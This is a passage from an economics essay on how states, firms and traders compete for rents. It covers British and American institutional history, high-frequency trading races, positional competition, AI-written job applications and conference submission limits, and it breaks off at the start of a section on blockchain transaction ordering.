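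The political scientist David Stasavage has argued that a parliament's veto protects creditors only if their allies control it, and that British credit depended heavily on the Whigs, the party closest to the financial interest. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) extends this argument to seven centuries of European history. States borrowed most easily where creditors had privileged access to decisions and the taxpayers who repaid the debts had less influence. In England, customs and excise duties paid for most of the early long-term loans, so ordinary consumers helped to pay the bondholders' interest. Three chartered companies, including the Bank of England, held more than 90 per cent of the long-term debt until the late 1740s. Parliament had limited the king's power to take, but it still granted valuable privileges to a few organisations. American states began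 to abandon this practice with business corporations in the 1840s.

Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, gives more weight to religion and to agreement among the elite. He argues that James II fell because his favours to Catholics alienated the Tories, who had defended his right to the throne. Koyama examined 66 Tories who sat in the Parliament of 1685 and in at least one Parliament shortly before it. Of these, 22 actively supported the Revolution, 18 opposed it and 26 left no recorded position. He concludes that the settlement's main achievement was a stable coalition that broadly agreed on religion, foreign policy and royal power, and that this brought peace at home. This coalition may also explain why the new rules lasted when earlier ones had failed.

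The Revolution is a poor explanation for the start of economic growth. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) estimates that English productivity was stagnant until 1600, grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and grew by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Growth began almost a century before 1688 and continued through some of the worst Stuart abuses. North and Weingast can still argue that better credit allowed Britain to defeat France, which had a larger economy but eventually went bankrupt. The evidence for this more modest claim about state borrowing is much stronger than the evidence that private property suddenly became more secure.

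### Protection from rulers and protection from cheats

England changed its king, foreign policy and tax system at the same time, so the effect of its constitution is hard to isolate. Beach attributes the conflicting findings in this literature largely to that difficulty. In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson instead compared former European colonies. They distinguished property rights institutions, which protect people from rulers and powerful elites, from institutions that enforce private contracts. They measured the first by limits on the executive and the risk of expropriation, and the second by indicators such as the number of formal steps needed to recover money from a bounced cheque.

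Simply comparing countries' institutions and incomes would be misleading, because rich countries can afford better courts and may find it easier to restrain their governments. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked for older differences between colonies that had each shaped one kind of institution and, they argued, affected present income only through it. For contracts, they used the legal system the colonial power had introduced, since courts in the English tradition usually have simpler procedures. For protection from rulers, they used the death rates of early European settlers. Few Europeans settled where death rates were high, and the colonial power tended to set up a government there that extracted wealth. In colonies where more survived, settlers demanded rights like those at home, and the resulting institutions often outlasted colonial rule. Acemoglu and Johnson then estimated how income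 varied with the differences in institutions predicted from legal systems and settler death rates.

They found that protection from rulers greatly increased income, investment and lending. Contract enforcement had little effect on any of these once they allowed for protection from rulers, though it did affect the form of finance, especially the size of stock markets. Their explanation is that private parties can adapt to bad courts. A lender who doubts a merchant can ask for collateral, charge more interest or deal only with people he knows. These precautions do little to protect him from a government that can seize the collateral too.

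The economist David Albouy showed in 2012 that the death rates were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Of the 64 countries, 36 had rates taken from other countries. The figures also mixed soldiers in barracks, soldiers on campaign, labourers and bishops, who faced very different risks of death, and Albouy argued that the choices of which figures to use tended to favour the theory. Once he corrected these problems, the link between settler deaths and the risk of expropriation became unreliable, and so did the estimated effect on income. Acemoglu, Johnson and their co-author James Robinson replied that he had discarded too much usable information. They found that the link remained strong if they capped death rates at 250 per thousand a year, which reduced the influence of the most doubtful figures.

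In 2005, Acemoglu and Johnson obtained similar results when they used population density in 1500 instead of settler deaths, reasoning that colonisers had more to gain from extraction where there were many people to tax or force to work. But densely populated societies also differed in their farming, technology and earlier states, any of which could affect income today. The settler-death measure has a similar problem, because settlers brought schooling and skills as well as ideas about government. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that restraining rulers matters more than improving commercial courts, but it is not a reliable measure of how much more.

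## American states in the 1840s: opening incorporation to everyone

After independence, American legislatures granted privileges to favoured companies, much as Parliament did in England. Anyone setting up a bank or other corporation needed an act of the legislature that named the company and listed its rights. From the 1840s, many states replaced these individual grants with general laws that let anyone who met fixed conditions form a company.

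Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast made this kind of change central to a theory of how societies control violence. In *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders* (2009), they argue that for most of history a fairly closed society seemed the natural way to manage the people best at using force. Only in the past century or two have some societies found another way.

### Why armed groups accept peace

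Olson's stationary bandit is a single ruler with a monopoly on violence. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) starts instead from a society in which several groups can fight and nobody can stop them all. The state is an agreement among these groups to divide the most valuable activities, such as trade and banking, among themselves and their allies, and to keep everyone else out. Each group earns a rent that it would lose if war broke out.

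A warlord who would gain 6 by going to war keeps the peace if war would end a salt monopoly that brings him 10. If a reformer lets anyone sell salt, and competition cuts his salt income to 2, he gains a net 4 by fighting. Tullock and Krueger treated the cost of such monopolies as waste. In a limited-access order, part of that cost is income that gives warlords a reason to keep the peace. North and colleagues therefore expect many ordinary people to hesitate over reform, fearing disorder more than high prices.

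The arrangement is unstable because each group's privileges have to match its strength. If the warlord's army grows and his gain from war rises to 12, the salt monopoly is no longer enough, and the other groups must offer him more or fight him. New weapons, a bad harvest or a leader's death can upset the balance too. But when one coalition collapses, another usually takes its place, so the type of society survives even though its rulers change.

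Limited-access orders vary widely. In fragile ones, such as Somalia in 2007, the coalition can barely hold together. In basic ones, such as North Korea, the state is stable and controls every important organisation. Mature ones, such as India, have many private companies and associations, but these need the state's approval. Countries can also move backwards. North and colleagues place Germany in 1913 close to open access and Nazi Germany nearer the basic type.

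### Three conditions for leaving

North and colleagues identify three conditions that allow a society to open up. The first is that law binds the elite, whose members must be able to rely on courts in disputes with one another instead of on their personal standing with the ruler.

The second is that organisations, including the state, outlive their members. A partnership that dissolves when a partner dies cannot easily make a thirty-year contract, and a king cannot promise it lasting protection if his successor may ignore the promise. The third is political control of the military. Once only the army and police specialise in violence, and both obey the government under settled rules, the warlord in the example has no army to threaten anyone with, so the salt monopoly no longer serves to keep the peace.

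These conditions let the elite extend its legal rights to others but do not force it to. North and colleagues use company shares to explain why it might want to. If courts protected only shareholders who were dukes, only another duke could safely buy a duke's shares. Protecting every shareholder equally would give the duke more potential buyers and raise the value of his shares, so he would gain if rich commoners had the same legal protection as he did.

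### How open business and open politics support each other

In an open-access order, any citizen may form a political party, company or other organisation, and the law applies equally to all citizens. Politicians and business owners still want rents, but competition makes them hard to keep.

Open entry into business protects political competition because it makes it harder for a government to cut off its opponents' money. A government that decides who may run a bank can ruin a banker who supports the opposition, but it has much less power over him if anyone can open one. Political competition in turn protects open entry, because firms that lose from a rival's privilege can organise against it and an opposition party can take up their cause. Wallis (2008), in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, gives the example of American import quotas on Toyota's cars. Ford and Chevrolet supported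 the politicians who promoted the quotas, but Toyota responded by building cars in America, and the government could not have kept its factories out without breaking the general rule of open entry.

If only politics or only business is open, the theory predicts that the closed side will eventually undermine the open one. For example, a government that controls water and electricity can win elections by threatening to cut off districts that vote against it. North and colleagues use this argument to explain why copied institutions often disappoint. They cite a study which found that laws making central banks independent were associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

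### Charters as political favours

By the 1830s most American states let nearly all white men vote, but their legislatures still governed largely by granting favours. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023), in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, sampled Indiana's laws between 1830 and 1850 and found that 77 to 91 per cent concerned particular people, companies or places. These special laws granted divorces, changed names and created corporations. Legislators seldom objected to one another's bills, because each wanted to be free to reward his own supporters.

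Bank charters were especially valuable. In most years of the 1830s, New York's legislature granted fewer than a tenth of the bank charters requested. The Albany Regency, a political machine led by the future president Martin Van Buren, gave charters to its allies. Lesser supporters received shares in the new banks, often on credit, and could quickly resell them at a profit. Charters also raised money for the states. By the 1830s, a tax on bank capital provided more than half of Massachusetts's revenue. New Jersey gave the Camden and Amboy railway a monopoly of the route between New York and Philadelphia in return for a block of its shares.

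These favours secured votes and campaign work rather than peace between private armies. The American case therefore tests the theory's claims about open entry much better than its claims about violence.

In 1838, after the Regency lost power, New York passed a free banking law that let anyone who met its terms open a bank. The state had 95 banks at the start of 1837, and the law added 93. Bank capital per head rose from $16 in 1837 to $29 in 1860. It was $9 in Pennsylvania, where the legislature controlled bank charters until 1860, and $54 in Massachusetts, which had effectively opened banking by the 1820s. New York and Massachusetts were also major commercial centres, so the law explains only part of the difference.

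### Canals without taxes

New York's Erie Canal, completed in 1825, soon earned more than its upkeep and interest, and other states began canals of their own. Paying for them was politically difficult. Suppose a canal costs 100 and raises the value of land by 60 in each of two counties, while eight other counties gain nothing. The canal is worth building, but if each of the ten counties pays 10, the eight that gain nothing vote against it.

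The state can avoid this problem by borrowing the 100 and promising that tolls will repay the loan. The eight counties then seem to lose nothing, though they will have to pay if the tolls fall short. Wallis, in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption*, calls this taxless finance. The alternative is to tax each county according to what it gains. The two canal counties would then each pay 50 and still come out 10 ahead.

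Indiana used both methods in 1836. It began taxing land by value, so that landowners near the canals would pay more as their land became more valuable. This won over the southern counties. Its leaders also added local projects for other districts and told voters that the system would pay for itself. The legislature authorised $10 million in bonds when the state's annual budget was about $50,000.

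State debts reached almost $200 million by 1841. After a depression began in 1839, the canals and banks could not cover the interest, and by the summer of 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida had defaulted. Two of the nine eventually repaid everything with interest, two negotiated reductions, and five repudiated all or part of what they owed.

### The new constitutions

Twelve states replaced their constitutions between 1842 and 1852. By Wallis's count, all but Virginia required general incorporation laws and restricted borrowing. In his 2008 paper, however, he counts eleven states, of which ten changed their rules on corporations and eight required general incorporation. Before issuing bonds, a state usually had to name their purpose, set a tax high enough to service them, and win a referendum on the tax. States made the two reforms together because taxless finance had often combined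 borrowed money with special privileges for a company.

Legislators gave up a useful power partly because voters could not solve the problem by changing the party in office. Indiana's canal plan had passed with support from almost every region. Voters sent nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Whigs, the two main parties of the time, to the state's 1850 constitutional convention. One delegate, Judge Kilgore, joked that he seemed to be the last survivor of the legislators who had voted for the canals, since the others had lost their memories. The convention banned special charters, and the record shows no substantial debate over the ban.

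Reform was most common where the parties were evenly matched. Five of six such states changed their constitutions, compared with five of eleven solidly Whig states and two of eight solidly Democratic ones. This supports the claim that political competition helped open business, but the numbers are small, and the debt crisis gave some states a much stronger reason to act than others.

### Why general incorporation laws were not enough

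A general incorporation law did little while companies could still ask the legislature for better terms. Pennsylvania passed one for manufacturers in 1849, but fewer than a dozen companies used it in the next five years. In 1855 alone, the legislature passed 196 special bills that created companies or changed their charters. In *States, Not Nation*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2021) conclude that the decisive change came in 1851, when Indiana adopted a constitution that banned special laws on a long list of subjects, including divorce and local taxes, and required all other laws to be general wherever possible. Most states had similar rules by the end of the century.

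Illinois waited until 1870, which makes it a useful comparison.

| State and year | All laws | General laws | Laws for running the state government | Special laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 1850 | 550 | 43 | 16 | 491 |
| Indiana, 1855 | 114 | 74 | 23 | 17 |
| Illinois, 1865 | 843 | 49 | 36 | 758 |
| Illinois, 1871 | 241 | 139 | 70 | 32 |

The number of special laws fell sharply in each state soon after it adopted a new constitution. These declines came nearly twenty years apart, so a general change in the economy or in public opinion probably did not cause them.

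The effect on business is harder to isolate. New Jersey had a general law for manufacturers from 1846, but between 1866 and 1875 it created only 145 corporations a year, most of them by special act. It banned special charters in 1875 and averaged 386 new corporations a year in the 1880s. Economic growth would probably have raised the number anyway, but New Jersey also gained on Ohio, which had banned special charters in 1851. Ohio created 2.2 times as many corporations as New Jersey in the decade after the Civil War and only 1.5 times as many in the 1880s. Many of the new companies were small. In 1919, more than three-quarters of the nearly 200,000 American corporations that reported a profit had less than $100,000 of capital.

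Massachusetts opened business without ever adopting a constitutional ban, and it had more bank capital per head than New York or Pennsylvania. Businesses still sought rents under general laws. Those that could no longer obtain a private law gave more money to election campaigns, hoping to shape the general laws in their favour.

The bans on special laws lasted partly because they suited party leaders. In 1868 Pennsylvania's Republicans proposed a law against voter fraud, but the party's Philadelphia faction blocked it until the city received separate rules that gave local bosses control of the voter rolls. Other Republican leaders then pushed for a ban on special laws so that local factions would have fewer favours to hand out. The state adopted the ban in 1874. As the two main parties became more stable, each could expect to lose some elections and win later ones, so both had a reason to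 keep rules that the other side could not easily turn against them.

### Britain's company laws

Britain opened incorporation at about the same time without a default or a new constitution. An act of 1844 let companies incorporate by registering, but shareholders remained liable for their companies' debts. Parliament allowed limited liability in 1855, and in 1856 it let any seven people form a limited company by registering a few documents. Parliament could still pass special acts, but it restricted them through its own procedures. Railways and utilities still needed individual charters, but Parliament set standard terms for them.

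In the northern United States, wide voting rights came before general incorporation. In Britain most men still could not vote in 1856, and France passed its general law in the 1860s under an emperor. These differences are consistent with the view of North and colleagues that either politics or business can open first. But we cannot use their theory to predict which will open first or how long the other will take to follow.

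### Do rents keep armed men loyal?

In *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) accept much of the theory but question why specialists in violence would join the coalition. They use the model described earlier, in which these specialists choose between taxing producers as members of an elite and robbing them as bandits.

Suppose a member of the elite controls producers who make 60 and taxes them at 40 per cent, which brings in 24. As a bandit, he could take everything from the producers he could reach, but they make only 20, so he stays in the elite. Now suppose better farming raises all output by half. The elite lowers the tax to 30 per cent, because producers now respond more strongly to lower taxes. The member's share rises to 27, but a bandit's haul rises to 30, so growth leads him to leave the elite and become a bandit.

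North and colleagues acknowledge that rents don't always stop elites from fighting. But van Bavel and colleagues show that we cannot assume a larger economy will hold a coalition together. They also point out that the full statement of the theory, the 2009 book *Violence and Social Orders*, offers no formal model or testable hypotheses. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

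They also dispute the book's dates. The book places the first transitions to open access in Britain and the United States by about 1850, and treats organisations in earlier societies as normally created by elites and dependent on the state. But from the eleventh century, ordinary producers in western Europe founded thousands of guilds, village associations and self-governing towns. Many enforced their own rules, and from the thirteenth century towns sold annuities that bound them in perpetuity. Some could also fight, and in 1302 Flemish militias from guilds, towns and villages defeated a French army that included 2,500 knights. Medieval growth was strongest in Italy and then the Low Countries, where such organisations were most independent.

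This evidence shows that lasting organisations could exist without royal support much earlier than the book suggests. It is weaker evidence that open access began earlier, because guilds that protected their members from predation also protected them from outside competition, which is limited access on a small scale. Florence's leaders also used the city's power to extract income from the surrounding countryside.

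### Growth in China

Modern China is a difficult case for the theory because it grew rapidly for decades while the Communist Party allowed no rival. North and colleagues do expect some growth under limited access. They think a rise from 400 to about 8,000 dollars per head can happen there, but they associate the further rise to 35,000 with opening up. They also argue that a closed society can import technology but will always remain behind open ones.

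China's income per head was about 13,000 dollars in 2024. After inflation, this is only slightly above the 8,000 that North and colleagues had in mind in 2007. But adjusting for China's lower prices roughly doubles China's figure, which puts it well into the range they associated with opening. Chinese firms also lead the world in making batteries and electric cars, so China is no longer just borrowing other countries' technology.

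A defender of the theory can reply that China has opened much of its business but not its politics, and that this combination will not last. Chinese citizens can register companies fairly easily, but the party can still punish an owner who becomes a political threat. However, the theory has no deadline, so a defender can always call further growth temporary. If a large country without great oil wealth reached the average income of western Europe and stayed there for a generation under one-party rule, the theory would be very hard to defend.

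### The people left outside

North and colleagues define open access by the rights of citizens and accept that citizens may be only part of the population. They suggest that an open order can sustain itself if a third or more of the people have full rights, but add that this figure has no predictive value.

Under this definition, a law could discriminate and still be general if it did so throughout the state. The Indiana constitution of 1851 required uniform laws, but it also barred Black people from moving to the state and denied the vote to those who already lived there. As states extended the vote to poorer white men, many took it away from Black men, and by 1860 only five states, all in New England, let Black men vote. In the South, slaveholders owned about four million people. Louisiana's constitution of 1845 opened incorporation while the state's planters were pledging enslaved people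 as security for bank loans.

The land boom that encouraged states to borrow in the 1830s also depended on taking land from native peoples. In 1830, Congress authorised the president to move them west of the Mississippi. In 1846, officials put about 300 Miami people on canal boats in Indiana and sent them west, partly along the canal that had helped to bankrupt the state.

Britain likewise opened its economy at home while using force abroad. It fought its first opium war against China from 1839 to 1842 and began the second in 1856, the year it passed its modern company law. In India, the East India Company had lost its trading monopoly but still governed and taxed millions of people who had no vote in Parliament.

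North and colleagues partly address the American case by saying that limited access persisted in the South for another century after the northern states opened. This explanation treats southern slavery and segregation as remnants of the older order. It does not explain why Indiana, a northern state, excluded Black people in the same document that opened incorporation, or account for the seizure of native land, from which northern settlers also gained.

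They also argue that once a society has defined its citizens' rights impersonally, it can easily extend them to more people without a revolution. But the United States ended slavery only through a civil war, and legal segregation lasted into the 1960s. Lamoreaux and Wallis make the more modest claim that later court challenges to discrimination probably could not have achieved much if legislatures had still routinely exempted favoured people from the law. That is plausible, but it also means excluded people had to wait for generations.

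North and colleagues report other commentators' suggestion that the international order was itself a limited-access order. Spain and Portugal divided their claims in the Americas around 1500, and the European powers agreed on rules for dividing Africa at Berlin in 1884–85, in both cases partly to avoid fighting one another. No African government took part in the Berlin negotiations. If the suggestion is right, a country can be open at home and still belong to a closed coalition abroad. The competition that protects citizens gives little help to people who cannot vote, sue or organise in the country taking their land.

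## High-speed trading: races that secure property does not stop

Opening business to everyone does not ensure that people will compete by producing. Firms that trade shares in London or New York have secure property, independent courts and regulators who look for fraud. They also pay for microwave links between cities, cables under oceans and space on the rooftops of exchanges so that they can act a few millionths of a second before their rivals. This is legal, but it is a positional race, a competition for rank in which each side's spending cancels the others'.

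### How a trader picks off an old price

On most exchanges, traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and a computer processes their messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Dealers post both kinds of offer and make their money from the spread, the difference between their buying price and their higher selling price.

Suppose a dealer in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 100.02 dollars each. The price of futures contracts on the same index then jumps in Chicago, and the fund is now worth 100.10 dollars a share. The dealer's offer is stale, and anyone who accepts it gains 80 dollars at his expense. He sends a message to cancel it, while four rivals send orders to buy. If all five are equally fast, each has a one in five chance of arriving first. If a buyer wins, he takes the whole 80 dollars,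 and the other buyers get nothing, even if they were only a microsecond (a millionth of a second) late.

The dealer therefore loses 64 dollars on average each time this happens. If he makes 64 ordinary trades of the same size between jumps, he has to earn an extra dollar on each to cover the loss, so other investors pay for the race through a wider spread.

Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives. It resembles predation because the gain comes from the dealer's exposed position, but the dealer made the offer freely and the news was public. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed the exchanges' rules. Even if every trader saw the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, the exchange's computer would still process their messages one at a time, and whoever's message came first would win.

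### Chicago and New York

Budish and colleagues tested this with the prices of the Chicago futures and the New York fund from 2005 to 2011. The two prices move together almost perfectly minute to minute but not millisecond to millisecond, so brief gaps open between them. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's summary of the study, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The profit from trading on each gap stayed about the same.

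In most markets, more competition lowers profits. In high-speed trading, the profit from each opportunity depends on how far apart prices move, not on how long they stay apart, as the economist John Cochrane (2014) explained in a review of research on high-speed trading. Faster equipment changes who collects the money and how soon, but not the amount. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York that cost about 300 million dollars and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. The Chicago–New York trade was worth about 75 million dollars a year, but traders could run the same race between many other pairs of prices.

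### The losers' messages in London

Ordinary market records omit orders that arrive too late, so they don't show these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, obtained through a British regulator's legal powers. The data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders who had arrived too late. The paper counts a race when at least two traders went for the same offer at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and one failed.

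The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds. The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races the winner's message had reached the exchange later than the first loser's, and won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the defeats.

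The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in a fifth of races if the purchase was valued one second later. The yearly total for Britain was about £60 million. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages had to be to count as a race. The British total is much more reliable than the world total, which assumes that other exchanges behave like London's. Both totals estimate the value of winning the races, not what firms spent to win them.

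The races cost an investor roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues think that households saving for retirement can ignore this cost, but that large investors cannot. They calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

The data are now eleven years old, but exchanges still compete on speed. Bulusu (October 2026) reported in *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* that CME, which runs the Chicago futures market, had recorded faster round-trip times while testing its trading system in the cloud.

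### What a race costs

The earlier contest for a fixed prize generalizes to n equal rivals. If the prize is worth V and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

A prize of 100 therefore draws total spending of 50 from two rivals and 80 from five. Each of the five spends 16 for a one in five chance of winning, and keeps 4 on average. If they all agreed to cut their spending to 1.6, their chances would stay the same and each would keep 18.4 on average. But the agreement would not last unless somebody enforced it. If four kept to it, the fifth could spend 19, win about three times in four, and keep about 56 on average.

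A race for speed can be even more wasteful, because the fastest trader nearly always wins and does not share the prize in proportion to spending. In Budish and colleagues' model, firms keep entering until their combined spending on speed equals the whole prize. Six firms dominate in London, which suggests that entry is harder than the model assumes, so the leaders may keep some of the prize.

The economist Robert Frank has found similar races throughout ordinary life. He uses Fred Hirsch's term "positional" for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with what other people have. In one of his thought experiments, people choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most choose the smaller house. But offered four weeks' holiday while others get six, or two weeks while others get one, most take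 the four weeks. Frank concludes that people work too much and spend too much on houses, because each family that buys a bigger house makes its neighbours' houses seem smaller.

Stronger property rights do not stop such a race, and they can make it more expensive. Suppose the five rivals believe there is a one in five chance that the government will confiscate the winnings. The prize of 100 is then worth only 80 to them, and they spend 64 competing for it. If a court ends the confiscations, they spend 80, so four-fifths of what they gain from greater security goes into the race. When armed groups fight over one another's output, secure property reduces fighting because it leaves less to capture, but here it protects the prize. The exchange's rules determine whether there is a prize at all, because they determine who is entitled to a stale offer.

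### Do faster traders improve prices?

Defenders of high-speed trading point out that computers made trading much cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree, but note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

A better defence is that a dealer who can cancel a stale offer before anyone accepts it does not have to charge other investors an extra dollar. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) credits this argument to the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Albert Menkveld, who expect fast dealers to be more willing to trade. But the dealer's rivals can buy the same equipment. In London, even the fastest firms lost money on average when others accepted their offers during a race, although they made a modest profit on their other offers. The six leading firms also accepted offers in races about twice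 as often as they had their own accepted, so they used their speed more to take other people's stale offers than to protect their own.

Faster trading also brings news from Chicago into New York prices sooner. That helps anyone who trades in the meantime, but it is hard to think of an investment in a factory or shop that would depend on learning a price 90 milliseconds earlier, let alone 5 microseconds. High-speed trading may still affect such investments indirectly. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) cites research that finds effects on companies' financing costs and investment decisions, though these effects vary by company.

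### Batch auctions, speed bumps and taxes

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. The dealer in the example would usually have time to cancel. If he didn't, the four buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price close to 100.10. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster than the rest would gain an advantage only if the news came in the last 5 microseconds of the period, a one in 20,000 chance.

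Exchanges have shown little interest in batch auctions. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) asked whether exchanges would adopt such a reform on their own, at a time when all 13 American stock exchanges still traded continuously. A later version of the paper, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), found no change, although Mary Jo White, then America's chief securities regulator, had named batch auctions as a possible solution in 2014. Exchanges earn money by selling fast data feeds and space beside their computers, so a rule that made speed worthless would reduce their income.

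Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent auctions, in later years every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, the exchange company Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its continuous market. The estimated saving of 17 per cent was calculated from London's continuous market, and no large exchange has tested it yet.

Speed bumps are a smaller change. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mainly by sending them through a long coil of cable. Because the delay is the same for all of them, it does not change who arrives first, but it gives the exchange time to update some orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that accept an offer, so that dealers can cancel in time. This would protect the dealer in the example almost completely,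 but it would also let him back out when an ordinary investor tried to accept his price. American regulators rejected one such plan from Cboe in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, and they see no broad consensus among regulators about what to do.

A tax on spending on speed could reduce the waste without changing who wins. If each pound spent on speed were taxed a pound, the five rivals would still pay 80 in total, but 40 would go to the government. But it is hard to decide which cables and computers to tax. Governments have found it easier to tax trades, which also affects people who are not racing. In 2012, France began taxing purchases of shares in large French companies. The economists Jean-Édouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that the tax reduced trading and made shares somewhat harder to trade, with no sign that the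 market worked better.

### When cigarette makers had to leave television

Rivals can also benefit from a limit that binds them all, as American cigarette makers found in 1971. In the 1960s they spent most of their advertising money on television, much of it to win smokers from one another. A company that stopped alone would have lost customers, and an agreement to stop together might have broken antitrust law. In 1969 the companies offered to give up broadcast advertising if Congress protected them from antitrust prosecution. Congress instead banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, starting in January 1971.

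According to the Federal Trade Commission, the cigarette industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell from about 360 million dollars in 1970 to about 250 million in 1971. The companies had another reason to welcome the ban, because it also ended most of the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements had been required to air since 1967.

The saving did not last, because the ban covered only some forms of advertising. The companies moved to magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending about 490 million dollars, roughly the same as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation.

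### Job applications that anyone can write

AI has recently made some races much easier to enter. Before language models, a freelance programmer could stand out by writing an application that addressed the employer's particular problem. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid between 30 and 250 dollars for a task. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Before people widely used AI to write, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by 26 dollars. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailored applications, since workers who put more effort into them were also more likely to finish the job successfully.

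Once AI writing became common, employers gave much less attention to how well applications were tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and simulated what would happen if applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent, but the combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because workers no longer spent time writing applications. These results don't measure the hiring that actually followed, but they suggest that the old race was useful even though it took up workers' time. A tailored application,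 like a duel in Allen and Reed's theory, could distinguish people only while it was burdensome.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened after some of the website's workers got the AI tool. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply fell by 52 per cent, and employers relied more on work histories. Work histories may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Relying on them also makes it harder for an able newcomer to get a first job.

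### Conferences that limit submissions

Researchers face a similar problem when they submit papers to conferences, which have a limited number of places and expert reviewers. If a conference accepts 200 papers and every author submits twice as many, raising the total from 800 to 1,600, the average paper's chance of acceptance falls from one in four to one in eight, and the reviewers have twice as much to read. Some of the extra papers may be valuable, since AI can now help solve important open problems. But each author who submits more papers leaves reviewers with less time for everyone else's.

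STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The organisers of the 2027 conference write in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and limited each author to five. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in early November 2026. The number under review may be lower, because authors had to withdraw any paper for which they had not uploaded an explanatory video by 16 November.

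ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set looser limits for 2027. An author can appear on up to 20 papers, but only one of them may have no author qualified to review for the conference. According to the STOC organisers, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 a year earlier. One reason is that the 20-paper limit affects hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2 per cent of the previous year's authors had submitted more than that. A more basic reason is that a limit on each author does not limit the number of authors. ICLR's organisers also acknowledge that newcomers could avoid the stricter limit by listing a qualified reviewer as an author of papers he did not work on.

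STOC's video requirement may do more to discourage people from submitting papers they do not understand. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and give a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. AI can help with the slides but cannot give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. An author who knows the work well could record the talk in an afternoon, but one who had only asked an AI model for a proof would have to learn it first.

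## Blockchain trading: profit from reordering other people's transactions

A stock exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so traders race to be first. On a blockchain, a public record of payments and trades that many computers keep jointly, somebody chooses the order. Whoever chooses it can often see pending trades and profit by placing his own before or after them.

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, called this profit miner extractable value, after the miners who then set the order of transactions. It is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, trace the problem to August 2014, when a trader calling himself pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners would be able to trade ahead of their users. Ethereum, the blockchain he was worried about, opened a year later.

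### Who sets the order

A trader on Ethereum signs a transaction and, traditionally, broadcasts it to the whole network. The transaction then waits in a public pool, the mempool, until someone includes it in a block, a batch of transactions that the network's computers carry out in sequence. Until 2022, miners competed with computing power for the right to produce blocks. Validators now produce them. Each validator deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as security, and the software randomly picks one validator to produce a block in each twelve-second slot.

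Ethereum strictly protects ownership of coins, which nobody can move without the owner's digital signature. But it gives nobody a right to a particular place in the queue of transactions. Block producers usually put those with the highest fees first, but they can choose any other order.

### A sandwich attack

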